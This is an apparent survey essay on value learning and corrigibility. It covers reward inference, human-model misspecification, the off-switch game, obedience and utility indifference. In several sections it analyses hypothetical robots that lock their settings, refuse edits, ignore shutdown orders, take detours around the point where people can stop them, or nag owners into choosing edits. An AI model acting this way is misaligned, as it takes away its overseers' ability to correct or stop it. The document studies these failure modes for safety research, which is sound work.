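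Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. The proof therefore assumes a language in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, are short. The researchers only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the empty ones. Their evidence is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so describing the sensible pair probably takes information beyond the behaviour. The argument doesn't depend much on this conjecture, because if it is false, the sensible pair ties with the empty ones and the robot still can't choose between them. The researchers also argue that counting running time, or requiring the reward and planner to be equally complicated, would not solve the problem.

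People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and expect that a few of them, with enough data, might be sufficient to infer what people want.

The theorem applies to edits too, because editing is something people do, so a full description of their behaviour already includes it. If the owner edits the robot to disregard morning choices, the robot can explain the edit as the act of someone who wants quiet all day, or of someone who wants speed in the morning and makes mistaken edits. Observing more behaviour, including more edits, won't help the robot tell which explanation is right until something other than behaviour narrows down the planners.

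### Assumptions that make preferences recoverable

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to work out what the person wants, because an observer could still mistake someone who pursues what they want for someone who wants the opposite and always acts against it. So they also assume either that the person is close to optimal, which rules out consistent self-sabotage, or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks.

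The household example can illustrate the second option. Suppose the owner has to get a baby to sleep on ten evenings, and everyone agrees that the owner wants quiet. If the owner picks quiet on eight of them, the robot can estimate the owner's reliability at 80% and use that figure on other days. But it has to assume that the owner is no worse at choosing in the morning, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

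Economists face a related problem when they try to infer what people want, what they believe and how much they discount the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't separate the three, but that beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is treated as known, as with a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Even with a correct planner, an observer who knows how the environment works and how the person discounts the future can recover the reward only up to a certain kind of reshaping, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). For instance, a bonus for entering a room and a matching penalty for leaving it can cancel out and leave the person's behaviour unchanged.

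Another way out is to look at how people decide, not just what they do. In a poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she expected to win and wants the money. If she went by Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose and wants to please him. Her reasoning would show which goal she has, but an observer would need to know what each part of it represents, which is difficult with a human brain.

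A learner might also experiment on people. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns how often each one works. An observer sees the picks but not the results. Suppose the user notices every success but also mistakes 30% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to the user to work 65% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 65% of the time, and the paper proves that an observer can't tell the two users apart, however long it watches. This particular bias doesn't change the user's ranking of the options, so an observer could still identify the favourite but would be wrong about how well it works.

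Confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, is easier to expose. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two as reliably as the observer likes, if the user starts out confident enough. But the observer has to spoil the user's results on purpose. An engineer who already knew about the bias could add it to the human model without running the experiment.

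### Learning the human model from data

Shah and colleagues also tested whether a machine could learn the planner. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping, or prone to temptation. Half of the twelve also acted with random noise. A neural network inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, using a planner that was either learned from them or assumed. The researchers scored each version by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn if it followed the inferred rewards.

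| How the network got its planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed the demonstrator was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed the demonstrator was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

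The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Nothing favoured sensible planners over perverse ones, so the network learned almost nothing useful.

The paper gives learned planners only lukewarm support, because the neural network approximates exact calculation poorly. With optimal demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. But the exact planner earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was noisily rational, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators. These results suggest that exact calculation is better only when the designer has a good idea of what people are like, though the study used no human data.

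Some recent systems drop the explicit human model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is known. They prove that with enough data this approaches the best possible inference, even if the behaviour is far from optimal, provided people behave after training as they did in the examples. The method also scored close to the ceiling on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. Because the system has no reliability figure to adjust, engineers who thought it misread people would have to edit the examples or their labels.

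Laidlaw and colleagues, whose assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft, keep a human model but learn most of it from data. The model predicts a player's next move from the current state of the building and the goal house. They first trained it by imitation, then found that the most useful models combined imitation with a search through possible future moves. In simulation, an imitation-based model standing in for the human finished 70.8% of the house alone in 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair finished 79.8%, and the simulated player needed only 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, so the model was accurate enough to be useful outside simulation.

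Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's 2026 building game, by contrast, uses a hand-written model of a person who picks informative moves. Biechy and colleagues also specify in advance how users learn and choose. So learned models have not replaced assumed ones, and the learned ones depend on tasks where someone already knows the goal.

### What a wrong human model costs

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) measured the loss for people who are still discovering what they like. A simulated person has 50 turns with four slot machines, each giving one point or nothing per turn. The person asks for a machine, and the robot decides which one to play. The person sees the result, but the robot sees only the requests. The table shows how many points the robot's help added over the 50 turns.

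| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the machine with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
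| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong model, people did worse with the robot's help than without it in every row but one. The near-optimal person had little to gain from help, and the small loss with the right model comes from imperfect training. In a separate test of inference alone, the robot's estimate of the payouts under the wrong model was worse than its prior for three of the five strategies.

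Some wrong models still helped. A robot trained with the person in the top row also helped the people in the next three rows, by between 0.33 and 1.76 points. It correctly assumed that they were learning, though it was wrong about how. This suggests that correcting the general kind of model may matter more than adjusting its parameters.

Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner has the right model of the human. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A robot that correctly models the person as an optimist can therefore learn which reward is larger. If an edit gives the robot that model, the robot can extract new information from choices it has already recorded.

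*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the human model has to be, and proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. It measures the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of demonstrations, there is then a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the inferred reward has a squared error greater than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by altering their behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

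The encouraging result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more popular again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

where c measures how strong the curvature is. With c at 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the error is at most 0.08, and halving the divergence halves that limit. Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models steadily improve reward inference. Strictly, the formula guarantees only that the limit falls, and the error itself could rise for a while beneath it.

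Their experiments found no such rise. They simulated short-sighted people and people with false beliefs about how the world works, in three grids and a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded landings by ten real people, trained a network to imitate them, and gradually moved the robot's model of the human from a near-optimal pilot towards this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. But they assume that the data identify one true reward, so they do not address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

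Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error passes a given threshold, and find that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. Schwarzer and colleagues report a related finding from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which is that assuming noisy rationality leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if the person takes the best action most often. An owner who is impatient every morning doesn't meet that condition. Hong and colleagues' results give reason to expect modest harm from modest errors of familiar kinds, but a robot can't tell from its data whether its error is one of them.

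### What behaviour could not have told the learner

Some edits to the human model give the learner information it could have learned on its own. Raising reliability from 60% to 95% is one example, as long as the robot may assume that people choose correctly more often than not and that their wishes stay the same. The edit saves time, and later choices can test it. If the owner then picks quiet 60 times out of 100, the engineers were almost certainly wrong about this owner, and a robot that infers reliability would detect the error.

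A change to the form of the model is partly testable in the same way. Optimists and cautious people act differently near a hole, so a robot that wrongly assumed caution could detect the error from people's choices if optimism were among its hypotheses. If it weren't, the edit would add the missing hypothesis, which no number of choices could do.

The edits that behaviour can't replace are those that define what counts as a mistake. Examples include "Disregard what people pick in the morning, because they regret it" and telling the robot that users mistake some failures for successes. Choices at the switch fit equally well with or without such a claim, so the robot can benefit from the claim only by assuming it is true. If the robot treats the edit as one more action to explain, the old ambiguity returns.

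This also means ordinary use won't reveal an error in such an edit. If the engineers are wrong and the owner really does want speed in the morning, the owner will keep picking fast and the robot will keep attributing those choices to impatience.

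## Would the learner let the edit take effect?

A learner can treat an attempted edit as evidence about what people want and still block it. Suppose the household robot controls access to its own settings page. After one quiet choice, it assigns a probability of 0.31 to hypothesis B, that people want quiet, so it plans to work fast on the next job. It can lock the page and carry on, leave the page open so that an edit by the owner will switch it to quiet, or treat an edit as a request. If it treats an edit as a request, it sees what the owner tried to change, updates its probabilities and then decides for itself how to work.

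The best option depends on how reliable the owner is, meaning how often the owner edits the robot when they want quiet and leaves it alone when they want speed. The table gives the robot's own estimate of the chance that it will work the way the owner wants.

| Reliability of edits | Page locked | Page open | Edit treated as a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
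| 100% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 60%, the robot learns from a request (B rises from 0.31 to 0.40) but still works fast. At 80%, a request raises B to 0.64 and the robot switches to quiet by itself, so it does equally well with or without the edit.

Treating edits as requests never scores lower than leaving the page open, because a robot that has seen the request can always do what the edit would have made it do. So once it has learned from the attempt, it gains nothing by its own lights from letting the edit through. At best it is indifferent, and almost anything can tip the balance. If the edit involved a restart that cost 0.01 points, the robot would work quietly and refuse the edit. The owner would probably be satisfied that day, and find out later that the old prior was still there. (A bug fix is different, because the robot can see by its existing standards that more accurate calculations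 are worth having.)

If the robot can't treat edits as requests, it has to lock the page or leave it open before it knows what the owner will do. It leaves the page open only if the owner's reliability is above 0.69, the robot's own confidence that people want speed.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the off-switch game in 2017 to study when a robot would let people stop it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person approve or reject it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the game with an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 points to her, with every value equally likely.

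Booking straight away is worth 10 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for Alice. If the robot asks first, she approves a good booking, which is worth 30 points on average, and rejects a bad one, leaving the score at 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

The general result, with U for the value of the action to the person, is

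E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of asking someone who approves the action whenever U is at least zero. The right side is the best the robot can do alone. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, though the advantage is smaller when the robot is confident. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything between −10 and 90 points, booking straight away is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If asking lost the robot more than half a point, it would book without asking.

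The result assumes that Alice's answer always matches her preference. Neth supposes instead that the answer is the wrong way round with probability ε, perhaps because the line is noisy or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself. In the second example, asking is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

so the robot books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Suppose ε is 2%. After a "no", there is still a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel. The robot would gain 45 points on average if she did and lose 5 if she didn't, so booking against her answer is worth about 2.8 points. The robot would therefore be willing to hear her answer, but would book the hotel either way. Neth points out that learning her answer differs from deferring to it, because a robot that defers is no longer free to choose after hearing the answer.

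This undermines much of the game's appeal. The hope was that designers wouldn't have to get the reward right, because an uncertain robot would defer to people anyway. But if people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to get right. An owner may also be unable to repair a bad prior, because that prior determines whether the robot allows the repair.

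Neth also questions whether the robot would choose to learn at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but his proof assumes that the learner maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditioning. Learners that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, sometimes prefer to go without free information. And a robot whose owner might change its update rule can't be certain that it will update by conditioning.

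The game also ends after a single decision. Suppose instead that it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the person orders it to switch off. Switching off would give up 99 chances to find something better, so the robot ignores the order and proposes the other action in the next round. This disobedience is fairly mild, because the robot doesn't carry out the action the person rejected.

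Adding "wait" to the answers people can give in the game removes the problem. An order to switch off then means that nothing else the robot could do is worthwhile, so it no longer gains by staying on. Owners of value learners may need a similar choice of answers. If they can object to a fast job only by editing the prior, the robot can't distinguish an objection to the job from an objection to the prior.

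### When the best robot disobeys

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from a long series of orders. At each step, a person orders an action, and the robot either takes it or does something else. As with the robot arms, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the person knows the weights. The probability of each order follows the usual exponential form, but a larger β here means a less reliable person. The steps don't affect one another, so the robot never has to give up reward now to learn something for later.

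The best robot averages the weights over its current probabilities and takes the action that scores highest. At every step, it expects to do at least as well as a robot that always obeys. It always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake. In that case, the latest order must be the best action under every set of weights that is still possible, so the robot follows it. If the person does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns the true weights and disobeys the bad orders.

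Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions and ten features, drawing the weights and features at random from a bell-shaped distribution and setting β to 2. Their robot gained more reward than a blindly obedient one, and it obeyed less and less until it followed only the best orders. Less rational people eventually gained more from such a robot, but the benefit took longer because they gave it noisier evidence.

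These results assume that the robot has the right features. Suppose it has only two features, and its slow, medium and fast settings score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No set of weights makes medium the single best setting. A person who orders medium may have an excellent reason, but the robot can't represent it and will never obey that order. In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but eventually reached the maximum benefit. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

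They also consider a maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores the prior and uses whatever weights make the orders so far most probable. This robot obeys a person's first order if any weights could make that order the best action, provided the designers also cap the size of the weights. It is therefore at least as likely to obey a first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights.

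A wrong β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does. The probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by β, so a robot that assumes twice the true β estimates weights twice as large, and the ranking of actions stays the same. A wrong β can change what the best robot does, because that robot uses β to balance the evidence against its prior.

A maximum-likelihood household robot would work quietly after one quiet choice and then follow whichever option people had chosen more often. It has no prior to reset. Raising its reliability figure or counting each choice twice would not change what it does, so the robot would have no reason to resist either edit and the owner would have no reason to make one. The robot would also change its behaviour after a single slip of the finger, which a prior is supposed to prevent.

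### A test for missing features

The maximum-likelihood robot's obedience to first orders can also reveal a problem with its features. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order during an initial "burn-in" period and check whether it would have obeyed each order if that were the only one it had received. If its features are right, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is no too often, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying after this period. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate.

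This robot switches to obeying orders when its model looks wrong, which is roughly what an owner would want before editing it. In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, it did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

But the test detects only errors that make people's orders look strange. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always does the bad one when it decides to take that action. During the burn-in, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's predictions look perfect. It passes the test and then repeats the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

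### A sign error

In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows θ. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever the person recommends.

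In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Losing 50 points in each of those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case scored the maximum of 2 points, they would raise the average by only 1.9. So the average is negative whatever the person does.

Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0 points, after the robot has chosen the risky option but before it does any harm. This doesn't help, because the robot can explain the order only as a mistake. Under the faulty reward function, carrying on is better than stopping for either value of θ. As with the robot arm that had no feature for keeping the cup upright, the true explanation isn't among the robot's hypotheses.

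A hard-coded rule that makes the robot shut down on command helps, because the person can always recommend the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

That gain disappears if the robot can find a route to the risky option that avoids the point where the person can stop it. The robot knows about the hard-coded rule, and it assumes that people occasionally order a shutdown by mistake. The faulty robot therefore takes the detour, and the average becomes negative again. Carey tries several ways of changing the reward to prevent this:

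| What the robot gets for shutting down | What happens | Can the person get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | The faulty robot takes the detour | No |
| A large reward | Even the working robot shuts itself down | No, it is zero |
| As much as it expected from carrying on, when the detour costs slightly more | The faulty robot allows the shutdown | Yes, 0.9 |
| As much as it expected from carrying on, when the detour earns slightly more | The faulty robot takes the detour | No |

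The last two rows differ only in whether the detour brings a trivial loss or a trivial gain. Carey suggests that it could easily bring a gain, for instance if the robot found another use for the shutdown button's parts.

By the same reasoning, the faulty robot would resist an edit that corrected the sign. If θ is 1, a repaired robot that follows the person's advice takes the safe option, which earns 1 point instead of 54 under the faulty reward function. The theorem that the best robot does at least as well as an obedient one does not apply here, because it assumes the robot's probabilities are correct.

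### When there is little left to learn

A value learner defers because people know something it doesn't, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. After one quiet choice, the household robot's odds for speed are 9 to 4. Three fast choices raise them to 144 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%. The robot then leaves its settings page open only if it thinks the owner's edits are right more than 99.3% of the time. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

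The problem can arise before the learner has finished learning. Suppose an owner wants to switch off a robot for good and do the work alone, and would get the right result 80% of the time. A robot that starts from even odds could watch the owner make nine choices, each 80% reliable, and would then have a 98% chance of being right about what the owner wants. If the robot expects enough work afterwards, then by its own calculation it does better by avoiding the switch, watching the owner and then taking over.

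Designers might try to prevent this by having the robot believe that it can't learn any more from people. But a robot that thinks people's behaviour has nothing to do with the right answer also has no reason to defer to them. It acts on the average of its remaining hypotheses, much like a machine with a fixed goal.

The same argument applies to edits of the uncertainty itself. A learner's prior, human model and update rule together determine what it would conclude after seeing all the evidence it could ever collect, and by its own standards, that conclusion is what it should aim for. If an edit would lead it to a different conclusion, the edited learner would pursue the wrong goal by those standards. The learner therefore has the same reason to resist the edit as a machine with a fixed goal has to resist a change of goal. In the household example, an edit that switched the next job to quiet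 looked like a loss of 0.38 points. By this argument, the robot would also expect a loss on every later job where the edited and unedited robots would act differently.

Defenders of value learning reply that the problem comes from the learner's prior. In a common illustration, the learner considers three candidate goals, none of which is what people really want. If the true goal were among them, the learner's refusal to shut down would either be right, in which case people should welcome it, or rest on a mistaken belief. A more capable learner should have fewer mistaken beliefs, so the problem should shrink as learners improve.

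The people who raise this problem mostly agree that the outcome depends on the learner's prior, but they don't find this reassuring. They hoped that the learner's uncertainty would let people correct it when it was heading for the wrong conclusion. If uncertainty helps only when the learner would reach the right conclusion anyway, the designers still have to solve the whole problem of learning values. More intelligence won't necessarily remove the learner's mistakes either, because what counts as a mistake depends partly on the learner's own model.

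This answer seems right about edits, since people want to edit a prior or a human model mainly when they think it is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about rewards and planners shows that including the truth among the hypotheses isn't enough either. The owner who is impatient every morning picks the fast option and regrets it. After three mornings, the robot is 99.3% confident that the owner prefers speed, and a smarter robot with the same human model would draw the same conclusion.

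The argument is weaker against learners that still have a lot to learn, because they have good reason to ask and designers could use that period to find errors in the prior. People might also keep improving their models of human behaviour fast enough to stay ahead of the machines, although nobody has shown how to ensure this.

### Making a skewed prior easier to overrule

A skewed prior is easier to deal with than a missing hypothesis, and a July 2026 paper by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac makes some progress on skewed priors. In their building game, described earlier, an ordinary learner that starts with more than two thirds of its probability on an L shape builds the L whatever the person does. Their robot treats the person's moves as deliberate hints and can recover from any prior that leaves both shapes possible.

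The robot interprets a person's moves using a chain of imagined players. The first is a person who builds as if alone, and the second is a simple robot that learns from that person. The third is a person who chooses moves with the simple robot's reactions in mind. The actual robot assumes the real person acts like the third player.

The third player has slightly different preferences from the first. Someone who wants the L and works alone doesn't mind whether they add a block on top or at the side. But the simple robot is a little more likely to finish the L correctly after a block on top, so the third player prefers the top when they want the L. If this player is perfectly rational, they place a side block only if they want the other shape, so one side block is enough to make the actual robot certain that they want it.

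The method gives an exactly optimal solution when every goal has its own best first move and making that move leaves the person no worse off. The researchers call such games "action-separable". Checking whether a game qualifies takes about as much computation as solving it for a robot that already knows the goal.

How well this works for real people depends on how strongly they prefer one block to the other. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.01 on the other shape, and the imagined simple robot has a β of 1 (a larger β means more reliable choices), then by the paper's formulas someone who wants the L gains only about 0.017 points by choosing the top over a side block. The actual robot will favour the other shape after a side block only if it assumes that people have a β of at least about 270. With a starting probability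 of 0.2, a β of about 2.7 is enough. So people can overrule a moderately skewed prior fairly easily, but they can overrule an extreme one only if the robot assumes they choose with almost superhuman precision.

The hints can also mislead the robot. If someone wants the L and picks one of the two good moves at random, as a person working alone might, a robot that assumes perfect rationality builds the wrong shape half the time. Earlier researchers had a similar doubt, that this kind of robot may be more sensitive to whether people really mean to give hints. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that it gives people more control over the outcome whether or not the model is accurate. That seems true for people who learn how the robot reacts, but much less so for others.

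Nobody edits the robot in this game. The method gives owners less reason to reset the robot's prior, because ordinary moves can overcome it. But the method doesn't show that the robot would accept a change to its assumption that people give hints, which would be the obvious thing to edit if it turned out to be wrong.

### Influencing which edits people make

A learner that allows every edit could still influence which edits people make. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the incentive to do so with an agent that should value either cakes or deaths and assigns each a probability of 50%. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask someone which it should value.

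If the agent doesn't ask, its best plan is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points by its current values. If it asks, it could hear either goal and will then pursue that one. If it scores each outcome by the values it will hold at that point, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points from asking, so it asks. If it scores the outcomes by its current even odds, it expects only 1 point, so it doesn't ask.

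Correcting the scoring doesn't remove every incentive. Suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake" but stays at even odds until it hears the answer. Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1 point, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent has an incentive not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would have an incentive to hear "cake" and might pressure people to say it.

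Armstrong proposes applying the reflection principle to goals: whatever the agent does, its present probability for each goal must equal the average of its possible future ones. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must then already believe "cake", so it gains nothing by not asking. The rule also has to hold given any fact. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other but doesn't yet know which, and a reliable person is about to say that the right choice is the harder one. That news doesn't favour cakes or deaths, so the simple rule allows the agent to avoid it. But the news lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, because it will now make one of something and not three. The full rule is

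E[P(goal is correct | h, a)] = P(goal is correct | h)

for every fact h and every action a. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this, and that the rule may be too strict to be useful.

A learning process is "riggable" if the learner can push it in a direction of its choosing, and "uninfluenceable" if what the learner wants to find out is beyond its control. In the discussion below the online essay *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, its author concludes that uninfluenceable processes can't be rigged. A process that starts at even odds and updates on whatever the programmer says is riggable if the programmer's words determine the answer, because the learner can influence what the programmer says, even though the process looks like ordinary learning.

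This difference affects whether the robot gains by influencing an edit. Suppose the household robot finishes three rooms when it works fast and one when it works quietly, and each room counts equally as long as the robot works the way the owner wants. If whatever the owner types becomes the correct goal, the robot gains by nagging the owner to choose speed. If the edit is only evidence of a fixed wish, the robot has to account for its nagging when it interprets the edit. Suppose 95% of nagged owners would choose speed, whether they wanted speed or quiet. Choosing speed is then no evidence of what the owner wants, because it is equally likely either way, and the robot gains nothing by nagging.

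The best policy for an assistance game doesn't rig its learning, but the essay points out that some legitimate rewards produce behaviour that looks just like rigging. A medical robot that knows an operation would help a patient, but is allowed to operate only with consent, has a reason to talk the patient into consenting. A household robot could also conclude that people want it to follow whatever is on its settings page. It would then have a reason to influence the settings, and doing so would break no rule of probability. To decide which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, the robot would need assumptions about what counts as real consent, and it can't get those from Bayes' rule.

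An unriggable learner may still refuse edits. The rule removes the incentive to steer what people say, but it doesn't make the learner act on an edit that its probabilities count against. Armstrong's other proposal does address this, by compensating the agent for a change of values. When its goal changes from u to v, its new objective becomes

v − E(v if the change happens) + E(u if the change doesn't happen)

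The two expected values are constants, so the agent pursues v fully after the change. Before the change, it expects the same total either way, so it has no reason to prevent or cause the change. In the household example, the unedited robot expects 0.69 points from the next job. After an edit that raises the reliability figure to 0.95, it expects 0.68 by its new probabilities, so a bonus of 0.01 makes the two equal.

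Indifference has its own problems. Armstrong notes that the agent would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that an indifferent agent has no reason to ensure people give it the right instructions, or to maintain equipment it uses only for shutting down. They conclude that no algorithm so far gives a system the incentive to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

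Carey and Everitt define three conditions that together guarantee a shutdown system won't harm people on average. The system must shut down whenever someone asks. It must make sure that people are vigilant, meaning they ask whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. And shutting down must not leave people worse off on average, so that the system can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

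Vigilance would be hard to ensure for edits. The owner would have to know how the robot was misreading them, and the robot can't point out an error that it can't detect using its own model. The conditions also allow some manipulation if the system does enough good to make up for it. In one of the paper's examples, a system cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

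## Must some model of why people intervene stay fixed?

A learner needs an intervention model to interpret an edit. For the household robot, this can be a single number, such as an assumption that people's edits are right 80% of the time. If the designers got that number wrong, someone may want to change it. To learn from that change, the robot needs a model of why people change intervention models. The designers may have got that model wrong too, so each correction seems to require a further model.

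This regress shows that whenever a robot interprets an edit, it relies on some model it already had. That doesn't require any one model to survive every edit, just as a rule that every meeting must have a chair doesn't require the same person to chair them all. The regress therefore doesn't show that every value learner must contain a model of people that nobody can correct.

Specifying a model of why people intervene in advance is different from protecting it against change. Designers specify the model in advance if they choose it before the robot sees the edits it will be used to interpret. The model is protected if people can't replace it, or if the robot tries to stop them from replacing it.

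Suppose the robot has seen one choice and one edit in favour of quiet, and counts both as 80% reliable. Its odds that people want quiet (B) go from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 0.64, so it works quietly. Engineers then discover that owners often change the wrong setting, and lower the figure for edits to 60%. The robot recalculates from its log, gets odds of 6:9, a probability of 0.40, and goes back to working fast. The designers had specified the 80% in advance and the robot had used it to interpret the owner's edit, but the engineers could still replace it, and the robot learned nothing about people from the replacement.

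So the regress stops wherever a system applies an edit without interpreting it. The system gives up whatever it could have learned from the edit, which may be very little. For example, a correction to the figure for edits is probably almost no evidence about whether this owner wants quiet.

A robot that controls its own settings can protect its specified model from being changed. The robot currently assigns a probability of 0.64 to quiet work being right and 0.36 to fast work being right, and the engineers' change would make it work fast. If it gives the engineers' opinion too little weight, it will refuse the change.

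### What working intervention models assume

Roboticists already use intervention models, though theirs describe people taking over a robot's controls, not editing its learner. In the model of Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a person takes over when their own action seems considerably better than what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

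Φ uses the bell curve to convert a number into a probability, so zero gives one half and larger numbers give higher probabilities. c stands for the effort of taking over. People must decide whether to take over before they see the robot's action, so the formula uses the action's expected value, based on their mental model of the robot.

The paper gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Suppose that stepping in improves the outcome by 3 points for a glass jar and 1 point for a plastic one, and that the robot can't tell which it is. Nobody steps in. What the robot should conclude depends on c:

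| Cost of taking over, c | Takeover if the jar is glass | Takeover if the jar is plastic | No takeover multiplies the odds of plastic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 |

Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand, at values from 3 in a lunar-lander game to 150 in a simulated button-pressing task. The robot uses takeovers and their absence to learn how to act and what people expect it to do. It can't learn c. It also can't learn that people choose actions in some way other than the usual exponential form, or that they consider more than the current moment.

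With this method, a robot arm learned to put a block through a tight hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while competing methods improved little. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* objects that this work doesn't evaluate whether the model reflects how people actually decide. That seems fair, since a model can predict people's takeovers well without reflecting how they decide. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may wait to see how a failure develops before they step in, which their model doesn't account for.

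*RLIF* (2023) uses a cruder rule in simulation, where the simulated person takes over with a set probability when their action is better than the robot's by more than a threshold. The paper acknowledges that this rule may not represent real people, and it also tests its learning method with a human operator.

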